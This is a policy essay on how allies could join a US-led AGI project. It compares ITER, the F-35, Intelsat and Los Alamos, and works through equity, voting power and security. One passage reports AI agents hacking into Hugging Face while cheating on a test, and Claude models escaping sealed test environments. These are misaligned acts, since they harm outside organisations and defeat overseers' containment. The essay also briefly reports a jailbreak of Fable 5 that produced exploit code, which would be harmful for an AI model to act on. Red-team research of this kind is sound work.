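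The European Commission (2003) put the cost of building ITER at €4.57 billion in 2000 prices. By 2010 the estimate was around €15 billion, and in 2024 the director-general announced a delay that would cost another €5 billion, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. The reactor was once due to start in 2016, but is now due to start in 2034 and to begin experiments with the full fusion fuel in 2039.

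Shared control only partly explains ITER's delays. The partners spent 18 months deadlocked over where to build the reactor, but Physics World also reports delays from the pandemic, cracked cooling pipes and a halt ordered by the French nuclear regulator. Any first-of-its-kind reactor might have run late. More recently, ITER (2025) reported that the project was slightly ahead of schedule and under budget, and ITER (2026) reported further progress in June. These are the organisation's own assessments, though, made against the 2024 plan, which moved the deadlines back.

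The United States has been an unreliable partner in ITER. It left in 1998, during the design phase, over the expected cost and the way the project was run, according to AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003). The remaining partners produced a smaller design at half the price. President Bush brought the United States back in January 2003, so it benefited from the savings without having taken part in the redesign.

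By February 2005, the Department of Energy had also raised the estimated cost of the American share from an early estimate of $513 million to $924 million before inflation, according to *Estimated Cost of US Contribution to ITER* (2005). Soon after the agreement took effect, the United States suspended its payments for a year for domestic budget reasons, which delayed the equipment it was due to build, according to CORDIS's *US suspends ITER financial contributions*. A Senate committee later voted to stop funding ITER entirely.

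The United States never came close to paying its full share of ITER's costs in any year up to 2017, by which time it had contributed $1.1 billion, according to Physics Today's *Scientific panel urges US to stay in ITER*. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* gives a total of more than $2.9 billion by 2023, adjusted for inflation, or about 9% of the international cost. Either later payments made up most of the shortfall or the two sources count differently. The exit rules may have helped keep the United States in, but they didn't make it pay on time, and the agreement has no penalty for a member that stays and pays late.

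### When the United States owns the core

The F-35 fighter programme, which Belfield takes as his model, gives contributors less protection. Britain paid about $2 billion to be the only top-tier partner. Italy and the Netherlands joined the second tier, and Canada, Australia, Denmark, Norway and Turkey paid smaller sums to join the third. Partner governments had some influence over the design, and their companies won work making parts. But the Pentagon decided not to give any partner, including Britain, the source code for the aircraft's software. Partners would depend on American facilities for important updates.

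In July 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme because it had bought a Russian air defence system. Turkey's contribution made its removal inconvenient but did not prevent it. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the aircraft, and the Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on moving that work elsewhere, a small sum in a programme that will cost well over $1 trillion over its lifetime.

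A contribution protects an ally better if nobody else can replace it soon. In AI, the best example is probably the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A country that offers money, or a building and electricity for a data centre, is easier to replace, as Turkey was.

Partners in NASA's lunar Gateway, a small station planned for orbit around the Moon, faced a different risk, that the United States would abandon the project. Europe, Japan, Canada and the United Arab Emirates had agreed to supply modules or equipment when the White House proposed cancelling the station in May 2025. Congress voted $2.6 billion for it two months later, but the partners had no vote on either decision. A module built for Gateway would be of limited use if the station were cancelled. An allied data centre would keep much of its value if an AGI project were cancelled,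 because its owner could run other models there, provided that Washington didn't also restrict the chips.

### What allies could offer an AGI project

Allies could supply money, chips, power, sites and researchers. In return they might get access to models, computing time, know-how or a share of the profits. Some contributions match particular returns more naturally than others.

| Contribution | How to measure it | What it could buy | Main difficulty |
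|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Dollars paid by an agreed date | Profit or computing time | American companies can raise money elsewhere |
| Chips and chipmaking machines | An agreed value for each type | Computing time and early access to models | Companies own them, not governments |
| Power and sites | Megawatts delivered | A fixed share of the site's computing time | Residents bear the costs locally |
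| Researchers | Years of work | Know-how that they bring home | Know-how can leak |

Chips are hard to count as a contribution. If the project buys memory chips from a Korean company at the market price, Korea has no obvious claim to anything beyond the payment. The Korean government would have to add something, such as a discount or a guarantee that the project will get its chips before other customers. ITER's fixed values for contributions would also need adjusting, because chips improve so quickly that the same chip would be worth much more to the project in 2027 than in 2030. The agreement should therefore reduce the credit for chips delivered late.

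Contributions of power and sites fit the Space Station model well. Suppose Norway supplies the building and electricity for a data centre, and the United States supplies its 100,000 chips. If Norway kept 51% of the computing time, as Europe kept 51% of its Space Station laboratory, it would have the equivalent of 51,000 chips running around the clock. But if the United States didn't let Norway run the project's newest model on them, its share would be like a laboratory with no astronauts to work in it. The agreement should therefore entitle Norway to the same models that American civilian agencies use, with a maximum delay of perhaps a month.

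ITER's equal sharing of knowledge would be much harder to copy. A country that learns how to make a reactor component still needs years and a large industry to build a reactor, whereas one that gets a copy of the weights can use them immediately. Washington could offer ITER's terms for methods of testing and monitoring models, which are useful to everyone and less dangerous to share. It would probably refuse to share the weights and the most valuable training techniques on those terms.

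### Why profit is harder to share than laboratory hours

Laboratory hours are easy to count and can't be removed by changing the accounts, but a project's profit depends on what it treats as a cost. If the project earns $300 billion from customers and spends $200 billion running its models, it has $100 billion left. If it spends that on a larger data centre, it has nothing to distribute.

Forethought's draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" leaves the budget and dividend payments off its list of major decisions, so the United States might be able to settle both alone. A project competing with China might have good reasons to reinvest its profits for years. But an ally that had joined for the money would want a guaranteed minimum payment, or a rule that reinvestment above some limit needs a two-thirds vote.

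Some of the project's gains could also go to parties other than its shareholders. The company that builds the models would charge a fee, the country where the profits arise could tax them, and the businesses that use the models would keep much of the benefit. If the project halved its prices, German shareholders would earn less, but German factories using the models would save money. A government should therefore work out whether its country would benefit more as an owner or as a customer, and most allies would probably do better as customers.

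The last difficulty is that nobody knows how large the profit would be. The Space Station has room for a limited number of astronauts, so in 1998 NASA knew roughly what it was giving away. The profit from AGI could be anywhere from nothing to several trillion dollars a year. The ally's share would matter little if the profit were small, but if it were trillions, an American president would face enormous pressure to renegotiate.

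### Dividing $100 billion

If Intelsat for AGI made a profit of $100 billion a year and paid out all of it, the money would go to four groups under Forethought's split.

| Group | Equity | Yearly payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $52 billion | $151 |
| Eight other founders | 15% | $15 billion | $36 |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | $10 billion | $1.34 |
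| Later investors | 23% | $23 billion | Depends on who buys |

The draft doesn't specify how the eight other founders would divide their 15%. If they split it equally, each would get $1.875 billion, or $27 per person in Britain, $15 in Japan and $375 in New Zealand. If they split it by population, Britain would get about $2.5 billion and New Zealand less than $0.2 billion.

New Zealand might not want an equal share, because founders invest in proportion to their equity. Suppose the project costs $1 trillion and has sold all its shares. Countries in good standing would get their 10% of the equity for free, so the investors would pay the full $1 trillion for the other 90%. An equal founder's share of 1.875% would cost about $21 billion (1.875 ÷ 90 × $1 trillion), roughly a twelfth of New Zealand's yearly economic output. It would earn 9% a year, a reasonable return on a safe investment but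 a poor one on a project this risky.

The countries in good standing would divide half of their $10 billion equally and half by population. Assume that all 184 other members of the United Nations qualify and share the money only among themselves. Malawi, a poor country of about 22 million people, would then receive:

- $5 billion ÷ 184, or about $27 million, as its equal share
- $5 billion × 22 million ÷ 7.48 billion, or about $15 million, for its population

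Malawi would get about $42 million a year, or $1.90 per person. India would get about $1 billion, or 69 cents per person. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get $2,700 per person, almost all of it from the equal share that goes to every country. Dividing more of the money by population would be fairer but would make little difference to Malawi at this level of profit. If the profit were $10 trillion, Malawi would get about $190 per person, a large sum in a country where the average income is a few hundred dollars a year.

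A different problem would arise in the early years, before the project had sold all of the 23% set aside for later investors. The draft doesn't cover who would receive the profits on unsold shares. If the project divided its profits only among the shares already issued, the United States would get 52/77 of them, or $67.5 billion. The eight other founders would get $19.5 billion and the countries in good standing $13 billion. If the project instead kept the profits on unsold shares, it would have $23 billion a year to spend, and the United States could again decide how to spend it.

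### Shares that foreigners already own

Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns a little over 1% of Microsoft and of Nvidia. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and state funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. SoftBank, a private-sector Japanese company, is one of OpenAI's largest investors.

These stakes come with little control. A fund with 1% of Microsoft can vote at shareholder meetings but can't decide much alone, while the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold special shares that carry ten votes each. Companies that build only AI give investors even less influence. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's board, and Anthropic set up a trust that can choose most of the company's directors. In 2024 an Abu Dhabi fund bought about $500 million of non-voting Anthropic stock from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

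Ordinary shares, though, compare quite well with the treaty design as a source of income. A government that owned 2% of a company making $100 billion a year would have a claim to $2 billion, slightly more than an equal founder's share in Intelsat for AGI. It could sell its shares whenever it liked, and it wouldn't have to stop its own companies from training large models. It would depend on the company to pay dividends or increase in value, much as a founder would depend on Washington.

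But shareholders have no special right to use the product. Owning Anthropic shares gave a foreign government no exemption from the June 2026 ban. An ally with a valuable chip industry or a good site for a data centre would therefore do better to use it to bargain for guaranteed computing time on the newest models, which it can't buy on the stock market. If it also wants the profits, it can buy shares separately.

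## Votes and vetoes: what Intelsat's rules would mean for AGI

To stop a dangerous release, an ally would need enough votes to change the decision, and a guaranteed share of computing time wouldn't give it those. Intelsat, the satellite consortium on which Forethought modelled its proposed AGI project, is a useful precedent because one country held a majority and its partners could still block some of what it wanted.

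### Why Washington shared a system it could have built alone

In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), and told it to build a global system with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any foreign government had signed an agreement. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that European governments considered threatening to build a rival but realised they didn't have the technology.

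Washington's main reason for sharing was propaganda. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, and a jointly owned network that reached poor countries would win more goodwill there than an American-owned one. The government also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, whose planned system would mostly have connected rich countries. It also needed some foreign consent anyway, because other governments controlled their own ground stations and had a say in which radio frequencies satellites could use.

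The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) says that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the satellite system's early years. It predicted that the Europeans would let COMSAT manage the system at first only if they got assurances about the permanent organisation. The deal roughly matched this prediction, giving the United States early control and its partners a promise to renegotiate. A later article in COMSAT News (1969) gives a more innocent reason for the temporary terms, which is probably also true: the technology was changing too fast for anyone to foresee everything.

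### The interim rules of 1964

Members held shares and votes in proportion to their expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The treaty text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the United States 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (The treaty's 19 shares add up to 100% only with an American share of 61%, not the 60.1% that Forethought gives.) Existing shares would shrink proportionally as countries joined, but newcomers could take no more than 17% in total, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6% (61 × 0.83).

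The governing committee had to seek unanimity and usually achieved it. When it didn't, a simple majority was enough for ordinary matters, so COMSAT, which cast the American votes, could decide those alone. Fourteen important matters, such as the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches, needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 more. Britain and France together could supply those votes, but France and West Germany, with 12.2 between them, could not.

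Canada, Australia and Japan, the only allies outside Europe, had 8.5 votes between them, so the United States always needed some European support on these fourteen matters. But for certain decisions about getting the first satellites into service, the required margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 after 60 days without agreement. If Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with Washington, the European countries could delay those decisions for two months but not block them. The American negotiators had insisted on including those three countries as a counterweight to Europe.

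The rule was sensitive to small changes. As soon as a new member diluted everyone's share, the three non-European allies would fall below 8.5 and the United States would need a fourth partner. Anyone copying the rule should check how it would work after ten or twenty new members have joined, as well as on the first day.

### How the allies got better terms

The promised negotiations opened in February 1969. In Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), the American chairman recalled that President Nixon expected his delegation to finish by the end of the year, but the talks took 27 months. Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970 with a package of compromises. The new treaty, printed in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in February 1973.

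Intelsat's new rules limited any one governor on its board to 40% of the votes and shared any excess equally among the others. An important decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of the supporters' share of the votes. On a board of about 20, the United States therefore needed three other governors to block an important decision, and it could no longer pass one alone. COMSAT managed most of the system under contract for six more years, and then Intelsat's own staff took over.

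The 1964 agreement didn't force Washington to accept any of this. It required the United States to call a conference, but the interim rules would remain in force until new ones replaced them. The new treaty also needed approval from two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the shares, so the United States could have blocked it indefinitely. According to Washburn, COMSAT's managers saw the change as inevitable because membership grew from 69 to 79 countries during the talks and they expected it to keep growing. He was an American negotiator recalling events from 14 years earlier, so he may have been generous to his own side. Still, a network is worth more when more countries connect to it, so COMSAT presumably had a commercial reason to keep the other members happy.

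The allies also won the right to set up regional satellite systems. Intelsat could recommend against a system that would do it serious economic harm, but it couldn't punish anyone for going ahead. By 1985, American regulators had approved private satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat, and Washburn pointed out that the United States could ignore any objection. An ally negotiating an AGI treaty should therefore be wary of asking for a loose exception that would let its own companies train large models, since American companies could use it too.

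### Two-thirds of what?

With 52% of Intelsat for AGI, the United States could decide every ordinary matter alone, as it could in 1964. Forethought's summary says major decisions would also need the consent of six of the nine founders, but the draft treaty omits this rule, so only the two-thirds threshold would protect the allies on those decisions. That protection would depend on who owned the other shares and whether those shares carried votes. Shares that companies bought from the 23% set aside for later investors would carry none. The draft also lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, which suggests that the tenth of the equity reserved for countries in good standing has no votes either.

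| Who can vote | Total votes | US share | What the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Nobody |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | Nobody |
| Founders and governments that bought the whole 23% | 90 | 57.8% | 8 more votes |
| All of the equity | 100 | 52% | 14.7 more votes |

Before anyone had bought the 23%, the United States could make every major decision alone. That would not change if companies bought all of it. If governments bought shares instead, the United States would need a partner only once they had bought more than 11% of the equity. The founders already have 67%, so those purchases would bring the voting total above 78%, and the US share of 52% would fall below the two-thirds needed for major decisions.

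In the last row, Washington could get its 14.7 votes from the later investors and the countries in good standing, so it could release a model even if all eight allied founders voted against it.

The threshold would work quite differently if the treaty required two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares. If only the founders could vote, there would be 67 votes and a decision would need 66.7. If the allies divided their 15% equally, each would have a veto. The draft says only that major decisions need a two-thirds "vote share", so the interpretation of that phrase could determine whether the US controls those decisions or each of the nine allies can block them.

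Under a rule like Intelsat's 1964 formula, a major decision would need the largest member's votes plus, say, nine more. The United States could then never pass one alone, whoever bought the other shares. But later investors could supply the nine votes, so the founders would lose their special protection.

An ally should also check that it would have a seat on the board. Forethought would give a seat only to countries that had made more than 1% of the investment. If the allies divided their 15% by population, the Netherlands would have made about 0.7% and New Zealand 0.2%. Neither would get a seat, even though the Netherlands makes the essential chipmaking machines. Intelsat let small members combine their shares to qualify for a joint seat.

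### Why vote share misleads

Suppose that three people own a company, with 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, and that decisions need a majority. Any two of them can pass a decision, so the person with 2% has as much power as either of the others.

A better measure of power is how often a member's vote decides the result. The Banzhaf measure is the share of all possible combinations of the other members' yes and no votes in which this member's vote would decide whether a proposal passes. The table applies it to Intelsat for AGI, assuming that the eight allies have equal shares and that the 10% for countries in good standing has no votes. The third row also assumes that ten governments have bought equal parts of the 23%.

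| Decision and rule | US vote decides | Each ally's vote decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision, founders only | 100% | 0% |
| Major decision, two-thirds of votes, founders only | 100% | 0% |
| Major decision, two-thirds of votes, with ten later governments | 99% | 0.3% |
| Major decision, also needing six of the nine founders | 36% | 14% |

The last row is the same with or without the ten later governments. The United States could still block any decision, because the others could never reach two-thirds of the votes without it. It would need at least five allies to pass one. An ally's vote would therefore change the outcome when the United States voted yes and exactly four of the other seven allies did too. Exactly four of those seven vote yes in 35 of the 128 possible combinations, or 27%. The United States votes yes in only half of the cases, so an ally's vote would change the outcome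 in 14% of them.

Under the founder rule, an ally with less than 2% of the equity would have more than a third as much power as the United States, which has 52%. Without the rule, the ally would have almost no power. Restoring this one-sentence rule to the treaty would help an ally more than doubling its investment would.

The measure treats every vote as a coin toss, but real governments don't vote that way. Canada and Australia would probably agree with each other more often than chance would predict. Washington would also decide which proposals to put forward, and could offer favours to whichever five allies asked for the least.

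Allies can counter this by voting together. Under the founder rule any four of them can block a major decision, so the four members chosen for their chip industries (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea) could do it without help, as could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If four allies promised to always vote together, their vote would decide 47% of major decisions, as often as the American vote. Forethought advises democratic allies to form a coalition before they approach Washington, and the European countries negotiated as one group over Intelsat.

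### Which decisions to protect

The protected list matters as much as the voting rule, since an ally has no power over anything left off it. Forethought's list is a good start but has gaps.

| Decision | On Forethought's list? | Why protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Which company builds the models | Yes | The builder could plant a hidden loyalty |
| The rules and loyalties that models learn | Yes | Later models could inherit a mistake |
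| When to deploy a model or release its weights | Yes | Nobody can recall released weights |
| When to start a much larger training run | Partly, through a safety policy | Danger could arise before deployment |
| Military and intelligence uses | Unclear | Allies could become targets or accomplices |
| Licences to train large models outside the project | Unclear | The US could favour its own companies |
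| Budget, dividends and the sale of new shares | No | These determine who gets the money and the votes |
| Cutting off a member's access | Unclear | Dependent allies would have no other supplier |
| Whether a non-member is in good standing | Yes | A bad verdict would end its AI trade |
| Changes to the treaty | Yes | A majority could remove every other protection |
| Which decisions count as major | No | A majority could call anything ordinary |

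The last row is the easiest to overlook. If an AGI treaty doesn't say who classifies a decision, the United States could use its 52% to rule that a new military use is an ordinary matter and then approve it. Intelsat's 1973 treaty let the chairman decide whether a question was substantive or procedural, but two-thirds of the governors present, each casting one vote, could overrule him. An AGI treaty could copy this rule unchanged.

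Requiring allied approval for every decision would be a mistake, since a project that needed six governments to approve each purchase of chips would soon fall behind. In 1964 COMSAT could sign contracts worth up to $500,000 without the approval of Intelsat's committee. An AGI project could set a similar limit at, say, 1% of its yearly budget and leave salaries, maintenance and routine testing to the managers.

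### Deadlock and emergencies

The usual objection to vetoes is deadlock, and the risk depends heavily on how many members it takes to block a decision. If each ally independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to a sensible proposal, at least five of the eight would agree more than 99% of the time, but all eight would agree only 43% of the time. Requiring unanimity would also let one government hold up a release until it got, for example, lower tariffs on its cars. Under the founder rule, that government would need three others to join it.

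International bodies once normally required unanimity, because governments thought that outvoting a state violated its sovereignty. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, technical unions began to use majority voting in the nineteenth century because unanimity was impractical and their narrow powers made it easier for states to give up their vetoes. Engineers would also run much of an AGI project, but its powers would be broad, so allies will probably want a veto on the biggest decisions even if Washington considers them technical.

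The stronger objection is that voting may be too slow. A rival might be weeks behind, or a hostile state might be attacking allied power grids with a tool that only an unreleased model could stop. If members can't agree on a release, the model stays unreleased, which is usually the safer result. But if they can't agree to shut down a model that is behaving dangerously, it keeps running, so it should be much easier to stop something than to start it. For example, the United States or any two allies could order a pause of up to 14 days, after which work would resume unless the founders voted to extend it. Each government could do this only once a year, so that nobody could use repeated pauses as a permanent veto.

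Intelsat's 60-day rule offers a compromise for decisions that can't wait indefinitely. If the members hadn't agreed to a release within, say, three weeks, the United States would need the support of four allies instead of five. This would weaken the allies' position, because Washington could wait for the lower threshold. The founders should therefore keep their full veto, with no deadline, over irreversible steps such as releasing weights or changing the loyalties that models learn. Washington could also be allowed to deploy a defensive model alone in an emergency, if its authority lapsed after a week without the founders' approval.

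A veto may have most of its effect before anyone votes. Intelsat's committee was usually unanimous, probably because COMSAT knew that it would need 12.5 extra votes and changed its proposals until the others could accept them, though the unanimity could also mean that the voting rules didn't matter. An American project director who needed the support of five allies would have the same reason to consult the British and Japanese governments early, if American law allows foreign governments a veto.

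### Where the comparison with satellites fails

Allies are in one respect in a stronger position now than when Intelsat was negotiated. The United States could build satellites without them, but it can't currently make the most advanced chips without Dutch machines. In its history of Intelsat, Forethought expects this to get allies better terms, although it might also make them hold out longer.

Most of the other differences favour Washington. Armies used separate satellites for their secret traffic, so the Pentagon lost little when other countries got votes on the civilian system. The same AGI model could write tax software and plan a cyberattack, so an American president would be much less willing to let other countries vote on it. The government also controlled all the rockets in 1964, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and most of the chips. Washington would have to buy,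 hire or compel those companies before it had much to share.

Losing a vote also mattered less at Intelsat, whose board chose satellites and set prices. A country that disliked the results could lay a cable or, later, join a regional system. According to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the board of an AGI project would by default have the final say over how its AI systems behave, and a member that lost such a vote might have no alternative. This is a reason to protect more decisions than Intelsat did, and to protect them with something stronger than votes.

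The timing of renegotiation is probably the most serious problem. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so a promise to renegotiate was valuable to Europe. Forethought's draft includes a similar promise to renegotiate within five years of AGI. But if AGI gave its owner a growing lead, the United States would be renegotiating when it needed its allies least. It would also have no reason to hurry, because the draft doesn't specify what happens if the talks fail.

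Allies would do better to write the later terms into the first treaty and have them take effect automatically, instead of waiting for a committee to declare that AGI has arrived. The trigger could be a fixed date or a training run that passes an agreed size. One option is to cap the US vote at 40%, Intelsat's limit. If only the founders had votes, the eight allies would each have 7.5%. The United States would then need two allies for an ordinary decision and four for a two-thirds majority, and any seven allies could outvote it on ordinary matters. Washington might well refuse that today, but it would be even less likely to agree after AGI.

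## Foreign staff and allied governments inside a secret project

An ally with a say in releasing a model needs its own people to examine the model first. But the project would be secret, and each person admitted adds to the risk of theft.

### The case for keeping foreigners out

A hostile intelligence service needs to recruit only one person with access to the secrets, and it can look for the most vulnerable. Each ally would add engineers, the officials who read their reports, and the computer networks they all use. A service that couldn't get into a guarded American site might find the project's test results on a laptop in an allied ministry.

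Allies also protect secrets to different standards. Japan had no clearance system for economically important technology until May 2025. Even the United States and Australia don't recognise each other's security clearances, so each researcher must be vetted twice, according to *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* (Sofi, 2026). Agreeing common standards with countries that share fewer secrets would presumably take longer.

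The law might require an ally to disclose what it learned from the project. In 2010 a British court made the government publish a summary of American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo prisoner, over US objections. Parliament has since let courts hear such evidence in closed session, but other allies' courts and freedom-of-information laws might still require disclosure.

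Allies have commercial interests too. A group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design Britain's first "fully sovereign" frontier model, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. A British engineer who had spent two years inside the American project would be an obvious hire for the group, and could bring home valuable training methods without stealing any files.

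The most serious objection is that the model's weights could be stolen. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a pack of cards. A thief would need chips to run the model, but the owner could never get the copy back, so a single theft would mean the project had failed, even if it had kept its secrets for ten years.

### How well the companies guard their models now

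RAND, an American research organisation, described five levels of security for model weights in a 2024 study. The highest level would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that nobody could yet reach it, and that companies would need help from national security agencies to do so. Anthropic said in 2025 that the security standard for its best models wasn't meant to stop a state that specifically targeted the company. Companies publish little about their defences, so it is hard to know how much they have improved since.

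In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. That year, Claude models also got out of test environments that Anthropic had meant to seal and into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An agent escaping is a different problem from a state stealing weights, but companies that can't reliably contain their own software would probably struggle to keep out a determined intelligence service.

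Spies can also get in without an allied government's help. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. A government project would need better security than the companies have, with or without allies, although adding people to a poorly secured project would increase the risk of theft.

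### The June order

In June 2026 the US government tried the simplest answer to these objections, excluding all foreigners. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for use in defending computer systems, and Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, went to the general public. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

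The government's order reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026), and the company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond (New Statesman, 2026). The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic to get a licence before giving either of two models to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. His letter gave no reason (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg).

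The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as customers in allied countries. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic disputed the danger and later found that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic was judging its own product, but its account is detailed, and the government hasn't published a technical case against it.

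A few days before the order, the head of the red team at Britain's AI Security Institute, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, reported "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, according to The Stack. This may be more worrying than the narrow jailbreak Amazon found, because a universal one would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. As written, the order would have shut out those British testers.

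Britain and the EU asked for exemptions, and Washington was reportedly unwilling to give Britain one, according to Chandler's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (2026). The EU had been offered Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

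On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which released Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic describes the organisations as American. So a French engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos again, but the French government's cyber defenders couldn't.

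A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. It also promised designated American agencies, but not allied governments, earlier access to its most capable models, with staff and computing power to help test them.

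### The two legal tools

The first tool was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The June letter relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and on a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Using that rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to the American law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

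These letters don't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had conducted no review in June and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The Commerce Department could therefore cut off an ally without consulting the department that manages alliances.

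The second tool was the deemed-export rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Green-card holders normally count as American, so a Korean engineer with a green card could work on controlled technology without a licence, while a colleague on a temporary visa would need one.

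The department previously held that using software over the internet isn't an export, in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests it may not have that power now. A software company with employees in Canada has sued on similar grounds, as Mayer Brown notes. If the company won, the ruling would mainly help an allied ministry that used American models over the internet. It would do less for an allied engineer working with the weights or source code inside the project, where the deemed-export rule has a stronger legal basis.

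### What nationality misses

The first lesson of June is that a project needs to check identities from the start if it might ever have to separate users by nationality. This is harder than checking who logs in, because models also run inside other software. National Law Review (2026) warned companies that foreign employees might reach a controlled model indirectly, through sales platforms or coding tools that send requests to it automatically.

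The order also did little about the danger that prompted it, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak as a foreign one. A better safeguard fixed the problem, and according to Anthropic it now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, whoever tries it. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what, if anything, the company had done to prevent access by foreigners.

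American AI also depends heavily on people from abroad. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures are several years old, and a first degree is a poor guide to citizenship, since many foreign graduates have probably become Americans. But a project that hired only people with American first degrees would have excluded well over half of these top researchers. Lutnick implicitly recognised this dependence in his second letter, which readmitted Anthropic's foreign staff before any allied government.

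### The British at Los Alamos

The United States let foreign scientists help build the atomic bomb. After the Quebec Agreement of 1943, about two dozen scientists from the British Mission, led by James Chadwick, worked at Los Alamos. Rudolf Peierls led a group working on how to compress the bomb's plutonium core with explosives, James Tuck helped develop the shaped charges used to do this, and William Penney worked out the effects of the blast. The Americans would probably have built the bomb without the British, but somewhat later.

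Klaus Fuchs, a scientist in Peierls' group, was a German refugee and a communist who had become a British citizen in 1942. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in 1950, and his exposure damaged British hopes of restoring the atomic cooperation that Congress had cut off in 1946. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

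The British had vetted Fuchs, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, accepted their assurance. A rule based on citizenship wouldn't have caught him either, unless it had excluded all British citizens. Today's deemed-export rule would treat him as a citizen of Britain, one of America's closest allies.

Excluding Britain would have kept out Fuchs, but not all the spies. Theodore Hall, a young physicist who also passed on the design, and David Greenglass, a machinist who made parts for the explosive charges, were both American. Moscow could compare the reports from Fuchs and Hall and be more confident that both were genuine.

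Greenglass could offer only rough sketches because he knew little beyond his workshop. Fuchs could explain the whole design because scientists at Los Alamos discussed their problems freely, and his work depended on those discussions. Limiting what each person knew would have reduced the damage from spying more than screening people by nationality, but it would probably have slowed work on the bomb.

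### What allies have kept secret since

Britain and the United States have shared intercepted communications since the Second World War, in an arrangement that grew into the Five Eyes. It has survived serious leaks. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, sold secrets from a shared network to Russia for more than four years until his arrest in 2012. The next year Edward Snowden, an American contractor, exposed British and American secrets. All five members evidently thought sharing was still worth the risk.

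The Delisle case is only modest evidence for sharing an AGI project. Much of what Delisle sold would have gone out of date, and no single file contained everything the five countries knew. The weights of a leading model would come much closer to holding all of a project's knowledge in one file. The Technical Cooperation Program, through which the same five countries have coordinated classified defence research for decades, may be a better precedent for joint work. But Sofi points out that the first 24 partners the Genesis Mission signed up, in December 2025, were all American.

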